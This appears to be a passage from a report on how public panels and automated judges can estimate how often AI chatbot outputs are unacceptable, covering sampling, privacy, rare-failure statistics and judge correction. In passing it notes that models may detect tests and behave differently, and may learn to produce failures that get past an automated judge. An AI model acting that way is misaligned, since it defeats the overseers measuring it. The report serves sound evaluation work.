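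A panel can therefore combine several designs, for example by judging 120 random outputs, 80 flagged ones, 20 on which automated judges disagree and 20 that drew complaints. The random outputs alone would be enough to estimate a 10% failure rate to within 5.4 percentage points. The organisers should shuffle the outputs and not tell members how each was chosen, since people may judge an output more harshly if they know that somebody complained about it. They should also report the results for each group separately. If the panel rejected none of the random outputs, six of the flagged ones, nine of those that divided the automated judges and 12 of those that drew complaints, the total would be 27 out of 240, or 11%, which is not the failure rate of the AI's outputs in general or of any of the four groups.

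### Who draws the sample

Whoever draws the sample can change the result without influencing any verdict. At present, this is usually the developer, because only the developer has the conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew random samples of ChatGPT conversations to measure misbehaviour. They left out conversations from business customers and from people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats. There are good reasons for most of these exclusions, and the researchers say that their rates best describe the conversations that remained. But people may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive.

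Even an honestly drawn sample depends on which users the developer includes and whether it samples users or outputs. OpenAI bases some of its usage statistics on a random 0.1% of eligible users and leaves out anyone under 18. A panel that judged one output from each of 240 random users would estimate how often a typical user meets a failure, but if it judged 240 random outputs, heavy users would count for more. Neither sample would show how the system treats users under 18 if the developer had excluded them.

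In a copyright case against OpenAI, the two sides disputed who would control the sample of outputs. The New York Times and other plaintiffs wanted to see how ChatGPT used their work, and OpenAI offered 20 million conversations with personal details removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), these were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business customers. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the court ordered it to produce all 20 million, partly because conversations without that work could also be relevant. A panel estimating a failure rate would also need to see outputs without failures, because the rate is a share of all outputs.

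European law may give outsiders more access. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with extra duties, including a yearly independent audit and data access for approved researchers. However, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, so they may not cover conversations without a web search.

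A panel's organisers could also take over the draw without holding all the data. The developer would number the day's outputs and commit to the list, and an outside body would then pick 240 numbers by public lottery. To check that the list is complete, auditors could send messages through ordinary accounts and look for the replies on it. If the replies to all 300 test messages are there, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of outputs missing from the list, for messages that resemble the tests.

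### Private conversations and substitutes for them

Removing names protects users less than it seems to. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied 1.24 million ChatGPT messages donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About 34.5% contained personal information. At that rate, a panel that read one message with each of 240 outputs would see personal information in about 83 messages. The researchers then removed messages in which users described themselves and asked an AI model to guess facts about the users from the rest. It guessed country and gender fairly well, although it mistook half of the women for men. The model had users' whole histories, so a panel member who reads one conversation would learn much less, but might still recognise a neighbour's story.

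In the copyright case, the court considered privacy adequately protected because the sample was a small fraction of OpenAI's records, the company had removed identifying details, and a court order restricted how the parties could use the data. A panel could have similar protections with a far smaller sample. With only 240 outputs, the developer could also ask each user for permission.

But asking permission would introduce its own bias. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, and half of users give permission when the output was acceptable, but only a fifth do when it wasn't. The panel would then find a failure rate of about 4%. Organisers should at least publish how many people refused and on which topics. They could also disguise a conversation by changing its details, but this might also change whatever made the reply unacceptable.

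Synthetic prompts, which people or AI models write for the purpose, avoid the privacy problem. They also let a panel judge situations too rare to turn up in a sample, such as a user describing the early signs of a stroke. But nobody knows how often real users write such prompts, so the share of bad replies doesn't show how often the system fails in real use. AI systems may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues had an AI model guess which conversations came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of those from several conventional test sets and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests.

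WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a reasonable source for outsiders who want to judge ordinary conversations and can't get recent ones, but a poor one for judging agents. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had newer OpenAI models write a fresh final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. The rates of bad behaviour in the new replies typically differed from those in real use by a factor of about three. A panel that found a 3% failure rate on WildChat could therefore expect a real rate of about 1% to 9%, before allowing for the small number of verdicts. For the kinds of failure most connected with agents, the errors in the rates were about 37 times as large as for the others,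 probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

### Failures too rare for any panel

Machines can judge far larger samples than panels can, but the rule of three limits them too. Sheahan and Carroll point out that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing a given failure only if that failure occurs in at least about 0.003% of conversations. At 2.5 billion outputs a day, that rate would mean 75,000 failures daily. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Pinterest does.

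Another approach is to change the model instead of the sample. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal workings to make a deliberately unsafe version, which gives harmful replies more often. They then corrected for the change. For $k$ replies from the unsafe version to one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the original is

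$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the chances that the original and the unsafe version would write reply $x_i$, and $h$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts for a thousandth. With 500 replies, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

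Their work also shows that one safe reply is weak evidence of how a model will respond next time. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When it gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it replied to each request 10,000 times, with some randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. So even if a panel sees and approves a refusal, the next person to make the same request may get a harmful answer.

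A panel would still need more than two full processes to judge 500 replies, all to a single request and most of them harmful. The calculation also requires the model's internal probabilities, which outsiders can't get for most commercial systems.

Some methods extrapolate from the worst cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful response. On a suitable scale, the ten highest probabilities fell roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extended to predict the worst case among many more requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. But a widely used model receives far more than 90,000 requests (ChatGPT received that many messages about every three seconds in mid-2025), and the method assumes that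 future requests will resemble the test set.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about specific outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One approach in the paper is to break a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance could be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. Researchers can estimate each step from a modest sample, but they need a score for how close each output comes to the rare event. A panel's yes or no doesn't provide that score, and a panel couldn't score thousands of near misses, so a machine would have to do most of the judging.

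## Correcting an automated judge with panel verdicts

An automated judge can label far more outputs than a panel, but its labels may differ systematically from the panel's verdicts. Prediction-powered inference combines the two statistically. The judge labels a large sample, and the panel judges a small random part of it. The average difference between the judge's labels and the panel's verdicts on that part is then used to correct the judge's rate for the whole sample.

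### How the correction works

Suppose the judge condemns 6% of a million outputs. The organisers draw 240 of the million at random, and the panel judges them without seeing the judge's labels:

| | Judge condemns | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel condemns | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Panel accepts | 2 | 214 | 216 |
| Total | 14 | 226 | 240 |

The panel condemns 24 outputs and the judge 14, so on these outputs the judge's rate is too low by 10 in 240, or about 4.2 percentage points. Adding 4.2 points to the judge's 6% gives a corrected failure rate of about 10.2%. In general, if $J_i$ is 1 when the judge condemns output $i$ and $Y_i$ is 1 when the panel does, the corrected rate is

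$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-J_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs the judge labels and $n$ the number that the panel also judges.

The correction adjusts for a sample that happens to be better or worse than average. The judge condemned 5.8% of the 240 outputs but 6% of the million, so the 240 were probably slightly better than average, and the estimate rises a little above the panel's own rate of 10%. The adjustment matters more when the sample is less representative. If the sample had happened to contain more bad outputs, so that the panel condemned 30 and the judge 20, the panel's rate alone would have been 12.5%, but the corrected rate would still have been 10.2%.

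The corrected rate is unbiased however poor the judge is. A judge that is too lenient on the million outputs is, on average, just as lenient on a random 240 of them, so the second term cancels the error in the first. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds at any sample size for yes-or-no labels. Even a judge that decided by coin toss would give the right corrected rate on average. It would reject about half of the million and about 120 of the 240. If the panel rejected 24 of the 240, the correction would be about minus 40 points, which would bring the rate from 50% to 10%.

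But the coin tosses would add noise. The margin of error would be 7.4 points, compared with 3.8 if the panel's verdicts were used alone. Researchers therefore usually give the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{panel's rate on the 240}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the million}-\text{judge's rate on the 240})$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is the full correction, and with $\lambda=0$ the judge's labels have no effect. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the panel's, which the organisers can estimate from the shared outputs. In the example it is about 0.8, which gives a rate of 10.1%. For the coin-tossing judge it is zero. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) points out that even a judge whose labels tend to be the opposite of people's can help, because the weight can be negative.

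An older correction uses the judge's error rates, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The judge flagged 12 of the 24 outputs that the panel condemned and passed 214 of the 216 that it accepted. If the judge's error rates are the same on the million outputs, a judge's rate of 6% implies a true rate of 10.3%. This is similar to the prediction-powered estimate, but its margin of error is 4.7 points, which is wider than the margin from the panel's verdicts alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this correction is always less precise than the prediction-powered one.

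The correction doesn't make the judge's label on any single output more reliable. The table suggests that the panel would agree with the judge on about 51,000 of the 60,000 outputs it condemned, and would condemn about 50,000 of the 940,000 it accepted. The organisers know roughly how many failures the judge missed but not which ones, so if a user complains about a reply that the judge accepted, somebody still has to look at it.

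### How many verdicts the judge is worth

The gain depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the panel's verdicts. It is 0 if the labels don't help predict the verdicts and 1 if they predict them perfectly. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about $\rho^2$, so a squared correlation of 0.5 halves it. They add that this is a fundamental limit for estimating an average, so a better formula can't reduce the number further using the same yes-or-no labels.

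The same relationship gives the effective sample size, which is the number of verdicts that a panel without a judge would need for the same precision:

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

For 240 verdicts, a million machine labels and a failure rate of 10%, it works out as follows.

| Correlation | Squared correlation | Effective number of verdicts | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
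| 0 | 0 | 240 | 3.8 points |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 300 | 3.4 points |
| 0.63 | 0.4 | 400 | 2.9 points |
| 0.77 | 0.6 | 600 | 2.4 points |
| 0.89 | 0.8 | 1,200 | 1.7 points |

The judge in the example has a squared correlation of 0.39, so using it gives 240 verdicts the precision of nearly 400. At £89 to £125 per extra verdict, as in the budget for a 50-person panel, another 160 would have cost between £14,000 and £20,000. The gain is worth having, but the precision is still that of hundreds of verdicts, not millions.

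Adding more machine labels soon adds little. At a squared correlation of 0.4, the 240 verdicts are as informative as 345 would be without the judge if it labels 1,000 outputs, 394 if it labels 10,000 and 400 if it labels a million. After about 10,000 labels, a developer would do better to improve the judge or pay for more panel verdicts.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the method in simulations with judges that had various biases and amounts of noise. At a squared correlation of 0.4, 100 human labels were worth 157 on average and 136 in the least favourable case. At 0.6, they were worth about 230. Below 0.2, the gain could be as small as 6%, and Arawjo advises against using the judge at all. The free software package evalstats includes these thresholds and applies the correction automatically. It does not report corrected results from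 fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30.

In one set of simulated yes-or-no cases, statistical tests on the judge's uncorrected labels found a difference between two identical systems about 37% of the time, when they should have done so 5% of the time. This happened even though the judge and humans had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a level of agreement beyond chance that researchers conventionally call almost perfect. Arawjo constructed another example in which the uncorrected scores from a judge biased toward long answers showed no benefit from a change that shortened an AI tool's feedback. The true benefit was 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, and the corrected estimate, which used 15 human scores for each version, was 1.43 points.

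*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting an automated judge's scores for length, without asking people, made the results worse for a set of machine-written summaries, because human raters also gave longer summaries higher scores. Whether a judge's higher scores for long replies are an error depends on whether the panel also prefers long replies, which the organisers can learn only from the panel.

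Percentage agreement is a particularly poor guide to a judge's usefulness. The judge in the example agrees with the panel on 226 of 240 outputs, or 94%, but a program that accepted everything would agree on 90% and be useless. This problem gets worse as failures get rarer. Suppose only 0.1% of outputs fail, and the judge still catches half of all failures and wrongly rejects about 1% of acceptable outputs. Almost everything it rejects is acceptable, and the squared correlation falls from 0.39 to about 0.02.

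A judge could reach 0.43 at that failure rate by catching 90% of failures and wrongly rejecting only one acceptable output in 1,000. Even with that judge, the panel would need to give about 55,000 verdicts to estimate the failure rate to within a fifth of its value. That is fewer than the 96,000 needed without a judge, but still far too many to be practical.

When a panel compares two systems on the same requests, the saving equals the square of a different correlation, the one between how much better people find one system's answer and how much higher the automatic judge scores it. Gao and colleagues studied this with six sets of human-scored translations. A judge can be good at scoring replies but bad at predicting these differences, for example if it recognises hard requests but can't tell which of two replies to the same request is better. Organisers who want to compare systems should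 therefore choose a judge by how well it predicts the differences.

### Sending the panel where the judge is unreliable

A judge may predict the panel's verdicts well on some subjects and badly on others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathy in conversations in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim proposes a two-stage design in which the judge rates every output and people then review a random sample, with more reviews for the types of output on which the judge predicts their verdicts poorly.

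Kim starts from the number of human reviews needed without a judge. If that number is 200 and the squared correlation is 0.7, then 65 human reviews are enough when the judge rates 2,000 outputs, and 100 when it rates 400. At least $200\times(1-0.7)=60$ human reviews are needed however many outputs the judge rates.

Suppose there are 500 outputs of each of two types, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. The smallest design that reaches a given precision uses 94 human reviews, 33 of the more predictable type and 61 of the other. A poor split of 150 and 45 takes 195 reviews to reach the same precision.

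But that comparison overstates the design's benefit, because an organiser who reviewed both types at the same rate would need only about 102. The saving over equal rates was 12.9% in Kim's most favourable comparison, where the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% where they were 0.6 and 0.3. A panel with 240 verdicts would therefore save between five and about 31. Using different rates requires no extra verdicts if the organisers already know where the judge is weak, but a pilot study to find out could easily use up the saving. A pilot that made the judge look better than it is would also leave the panel with too few verdicts.

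Kim's examples assume that human ratings vary equally within each type of output. Failure rates usually differ between types, so the organisers should account for both the failure rate and how well the judge predicts the panel. The best share of verdicts for a type is proportional to its share of outputs times $\sqrt{p(1-p)(1-\rho^2)}$, where $p$ is its failure rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the panel's verdicts within that type. This is the Neyman rule with the extra factor $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

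A single weight $\lambda$ has to suit all outputs. If a judge is informative about medical replies and misleading about jokes, the two effects can cancel out, and the best single weight may be close to zero even though half the labels are useful. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, instead keep the judge's labels only for outputs where the labels look informative. The corrected rate stays unbiased because they apply the same filter to the outputs that people have judged and to the rest.

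They tested this on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. They used GPT-5.2 as the judge to estimate how often an early GPT-4 Turbo beat its opponents. The judge agreed with human voters in 72% of comparisons, but its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.18 with theirs, or a squared correlation of 0.03. GPT-4 Turbo won 76% of its comparisons, so a program that always voted for it would have agreed with people more often than GPT-5.2 did.

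With 100 to 500 human votes and 1,000 or 2,000 machine labels, the usual weighted correction barely improved on the human votes alone, as expected from the low correlation. The filtered version had clearly smaller errors in every setting. Xu and Sun built the filter by training a classifier to predict from the text when GPT-5.2 and human voters would agree. Training such a classifier may be harder for a panel, because LMArena has tens of thousands of votes and a panel has only a few hundred verdicts.

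LMArena's voters also differ from a panel in ways that could affect the correlation. They vote alone and without preparation for the reply they prefer. The verdicts of a panel that has heard the arguments and agreed on what counts as unacceptable may be more predictable, or less so if the discussion raises considerations that the automated judge doesn't take into account. Only a trial with a real panel would show which.

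### The limit of twice the data

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a stricter limit for judges that are no better than the model they judge. The result first appeared in 2024, with the subtitle "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". Let $b$ be the share of the tested model's outputs that are truly acceptable, and let $a$ be the share of outputs on which the judge's label matches the truth. If

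$$0.5\le a\le b$$

then the squared correlation is at most 0.5, and the human labels are worth at most twice their number, however many outputs the judge labels.

The theorem assumes that both the truth and the judge's labels are yes or no, and that people label a uniformly random sample. It also assumes that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels, without modelling the content of the outputs. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give a probability instead of a yes or no, but only for the weighted correction described above.

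Dorner and colleagues have quiz-like tasks in mind, where answering a question and marking an answer are about equally hard. For these tasks, the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, which is likely when the tested model is the newest and best. The condition means something different for value judgments, because writing acceptable replies and predicting what a panel will accept are different skills. An older judge may therefore still be able to assess a newer model. Dorner and colleagues also say that the limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge.

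However, the inequality can hold for any reason, and a panel can check it by counting. Since $1-b$ is the failure rate and $1-a$ is the rate at which the judge and the panel disagree, the limit applies whenever they disagree on at least as many outputs as the panel condemns. In the example, they disagree on 14 outputs and the panel condemns 24, so the limit of two doesn't apply, but a more general version of the theorem does. If the judge makes $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the tested model, with $\epsilon$ no greater than 1, the labels are worth at most $2/\epsilon$ times their number. Here $\epsilon$ is 14/24, so the limit is about 3.4 times, and the actual gain is only about 1.65 times.

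In Xu and Sun's test, the judge agreed with people 72% of the time and the model won 76% of the time, so the condition held for real human preferences. It will almost certainly hold when failures are rare. If one output in 1,000 fails, the judge must disagree with the panel on fewer than one output in 1,000 to avoid the limit. Two groups from the same panel would probably disagree with each other more often than that.

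Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible gains on a multiple-choice test and on chatbot replies that experts had compared. With yes-or-no labels, the gains stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability helped somewhat. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the tested model, so it still holds when both are replaced with better ones.

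### How the correction goes wrong

The panel needs to see some of the outputs that the judge accepted, even though showing it only the rejected ones would save time. In the example, the panel would agree with 86% of the rejections, so organisers who showed it only those outputs would estimate the failure rate at 86% of 6%, or about 5.1%. The true rate is about twice that, because the judge accepted as many failures as it caught. Correcting the judge with outputs that drew complaints would be just as unreliable, since the judge may make different mistakes on those outputs than on the rest.

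Organisers can make some outputs more likely than others to reach the panel, as long as they know each output's chance of selection. They then divide each difference between the panel's verdict and the judge's by that chance, as Pinterest does with its safety labels. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend this to platforms that use earlier answers to choose what people compare next. In synthetic tests, their method cut the cost of comparisons by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that some random sampling must continue for as long as the judge is imperfect.

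The organisers also have to keep the shared outputs separate from those they use to improve the judge. If a developer reads the 12 failures that the judge missed and rewrites the judge's instructions until it catches them, the judge will do better on those 240 outputs than on the rest of the million, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments like this as cheating. A panel could set aside 60 of its 240 verdicts for improving the judge. If the improvements raised the squared correlation from 0.39 to about 0.55, the remaining 180 would give as precise an estimate as all 240 would with the original judge.

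A judge may miss the same errors that the tested model makes, especially if the same company built both. When a chatbot gives the adult dose of a medicine for a toddler, a judge trained on similar data may not notice the mistake. If such failures are common, the panel's random sample will include some and the correction will account for them, although the judge will save little work. If they occur once in 1,000 outputs, the panel's 240 will probably contain none. The million machine labels will then make the estimate look reliable even though nobody has checked an output with this kind of failure.

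Using several automated judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested this mainly with position bias, a judge's preference for a reply because of where it appears. Its methods for filtering out shared errors require about 100 trusted labels, so people are still needed.

The formulas are most misleading when the panel and the judge never disagree. If they agree on all 240 outputs, the estimated correction and its estimated margin of error are both zero, as if the judge were perfect. By the rule of three, the judge could still be wrong on up to 1.25% of outputs. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to the sample, one that the judge wrongly rejects and one that it wrongly accepts. This gives a more realistic margin of about 1.1 percentage points.

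The correction also treats the panel's verdicts as the truth. Kim considers this reasonable when disagreement between people is only noise, but not when the question itself is ambiguous. Even noise can bias the correction, however. Suppose a judge predicted perfectly what most of the public would decide after the panel's preparation, and condemned 10% of outputs. If small groups gave the wrong verdict 5% of the time in either direction, they would condemn 14%. The correction would then raise the judge's rate from 10% to 14%, and the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the panel's would be only about 0.6. The organisers would first have to correct the panel's rate for the mistakes of small groups.

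A new model release can abruptly change the size of the correction. Developers often fine-tune judges, or train them further on examples of good judgments. According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026), this can make a small judge better than a larger general-purpose model and less prone to common biases. But a judge that learned from one release's mistakes may miss new kinds of mistakes in the next release. If the developer also used the judge to train the new model, the model may have learned to write whatever the judge accepts.

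Suppose the judge fails 3% of the new release's outputs, down from 6% for the old one. Adding the old correction of 4.2 points gives a failure rate of 7.2%, while assuming that the judge still catches half of all failures gives 4.2%. If the new model has only become better at getting failures past the judge, the rate could still be 10%. Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge's bias can vary wildly from one model to another, so it has to be estimated again for each. The panel therefore has to judge outputs from the new release.

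## Extending panel judgment through written criteria and simulated members

Panel verdicts can correct an automated judge's failure rate, but they don't improve its label on any single output. To judge outputs that no panel has seen, the software needs more information about what the members think. People can write criteria for the software to apply, or the software can learn from each person's past votes to predict how that person would have voted.

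### Principles and objectives from the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train a chatbot on principles from the public. The AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

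Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the product of the shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g)$$

A statement with 90% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.36. The cut-off was about 0.72, the score for roughly 85% support in both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, because even the smaller group can block a statement. But it protects only the groups the software finds, and a 5% minority spread across both could block very little.

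The researchers also made some choices without the public. They set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list of principles. They merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They dropped a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot couldn't do so. An agent that can send emails could, so a panel today might want to discuss the statement.

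An AI model then used the principles to choose between pairs of replies, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those choices. This chatbot showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles, on all nine dimensions tested, and was equally good at maths and language. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed the public's principles, and they let the model settle conflicts between principles. Settling those conflicts is the hardest part of a panel's work. The parent who wants to read a teenager's messages, for example, has to weigh safety against privacy, and nearly everyone values both.

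People who compare replies may also mix up values and predictions. Someone who wants a user in a health crisis to survive may choose the more dangerous reply because they know little about medicine. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the work between the public and experts. About 300 Americans discussed what chatbots should achieve in conversations about mental health. GPT-4 drafted objectives from their statements, seven mental health experts refined them, and about 300 other members of the public voted on the refined objectives. The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each of three kinds of conversation, and an AI model scored replies on how well they followed the rules.

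Between 96% and 98% of the public supported each set of objectives. In an earlier process that asked about a policy for such conversations instead, 76% supported the policy. The researchers suspect that separating values from predictions reveals more common ground. Support for the objectives was probably also higher because broad objectives rule out little.

The AI's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' assessments of 65 replies. When one reply served the objectives and another worked against them, the AI scored the better one higher 96% of the time. This is good evidence that software can apply experts' rules roughly as the experts would. It doesn't show that the public would have agreed, because nobody asked them to judge the replies. For questions like the right dose of a medicine, a panel could also have experts write the rules and software apply them, but it would still have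 to decide how to trade one objective against another.

### Criteria for particular prompts

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tried to get closer to individual outputs by surveying about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries. Each saw between five and 20 invented prompts on which people were likely to disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. They also rated ready-made criteria for a good reply and could write their own. OpenAI did not choose the respondents by lottery, and they answered alone, without expert briefings or discussion. A citizen panel might therefore have written different criteria.

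OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same replies by the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But the company points out that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. Tests of a panel's criteria should therefore include a run without them, to show how much the criteria add.

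*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) published the criteria from this study as a dataset. It contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, left after AI models removed unclear, contradictory and irrelevant ones. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (a reply should avoid this) to 10 (a reply should do this). Some of the remaining criteria still contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. The researchers therefore also made a shorter version, with up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt.

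In the full version, a reply's score is the sum over the criteria it satisfies of

$$\bar r_i\,n_i^{1/4}$$

divided by the highest total that any reply could get. Here $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of criterion $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it. Participants never saw each other's criteria, so only the author rated a criterion that a participant had written. With this formula, a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people gave an average of 5. That gives a lot of influence to a person with an unusual but strong opinion. Whether it should is a question for the panel.

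To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. When they combined everyone's rankings into a single order for each prompt, the scores matched that order on about 75% of pairs. The full and short versions did almost equally well.

The two figures are compatible because people disagree. Suppose the crowd typically splits 70–30 over a pair of replies. Software that picks the crowd's favourite 75% of the time then matches a single person's choice 60% of the time, since $0.75\times0.7+0.25\times0.3=0.6$. Software that always picked the favourite would match a single person only 70% of the time.

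One of the three replies to each prompt was an AI rewrite intended to satisfy the criteria, so the 75% may partly show that people like such rewrites. On the four replies that participants had ranked in the first study, the scores matched the crowd on only 61% of pairs, or 58% for the short version. The researchers warn against comparing the two tests directly because the sets of replies differed. But the scores of the four earlier replies were further apart, which should have made them easier to rank.

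The test also roughly indicates how well criteria reproduce the judgments of the people who wrote them, since 685 of the raters had taken part in the first study and now judged new replies to the same prompts. The scores predicted preferences a little over 60% of the time, both for these raters and for the 297 newcomers. The criteria seem to reflect what people in general like about a reply more than what the people who wrote them would decide.

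A panel that accepts or rejects outputs needs more than this. If the software gave the wrong verdict 25% of the time in either direction, a true failure rate of 5% would appear as 27.5%, and only about one in seven of the outputs it rejected would be unacceptable. Most outputs are much less contested than CoVal's prompts, so the error rate would probably be lower, but developers should measure it before using the scores as verdicts.

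The criteria also cover only the prompts that people wrote them for, while ChatGPT receives billions a day. General criteria would cover more prompts, but they may predict what people want less well. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested criteria for judging long research reports written by AI. General criteria written by people predicted readers' preferences hardly better than chance. Criteria that software generated for each question did much better, but only when the software had been trained on people's preferences. Asking a strong model such as GPT-5 to write them wasn't enough. A panel could use trained software to write criteria for new prompts, but these would be predictions of what the members would have written, so the members would have to check some of them.

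### Who decides what a criterion means

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three AI judges from different companies whether replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The prompts forced a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and being honest about a business plan. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles.

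The rule for combining judges' verdicts greatly affects the measured failure rate. The researchers took the prompts that most divided five OpenAI models and counted those on which all five broke the Spec. The share was 9.7% when a majority of the judges had to object to a reply, and 49.4% when one objection was enough. A panel that hands over its criteria without specifying this rule would leave somebody else to make a choice that can change the result fivefold.

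*BMMS* (2026) reports a similar problem with single judges. Reading the same 40 stored replies, different AI judges found 9, 14 or 17 cases of GPT-4o breaking its firm rules. The judges still ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so they may be more useful for comparing models than for measuring how often one fails. *SpecEval* (2025) found that judges from Google and OpenAI slightly favoured their own companies' outputs, which is a good reason not to let a developer choose the judge.

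Even careful rewording can change verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave AI judges safety rules in their original wording and in rewrites that three people had checked for unchanged meaning. With four small models, the rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal random variation. For three of the four, moving exceptions into a section at the front changed the most verdicts. Making the rules more lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction, so the judges did respond to the rules' content.

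A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes when the researchers reworded the rules, so this problem may shrink as judges improve. But somebody nearly always edits what the public writes, as Huang and colleagues did with their principles. Organisers could have the judge assess the same outputs under both the members' wording and the edited wording, then show the members any output whose verdict changes.

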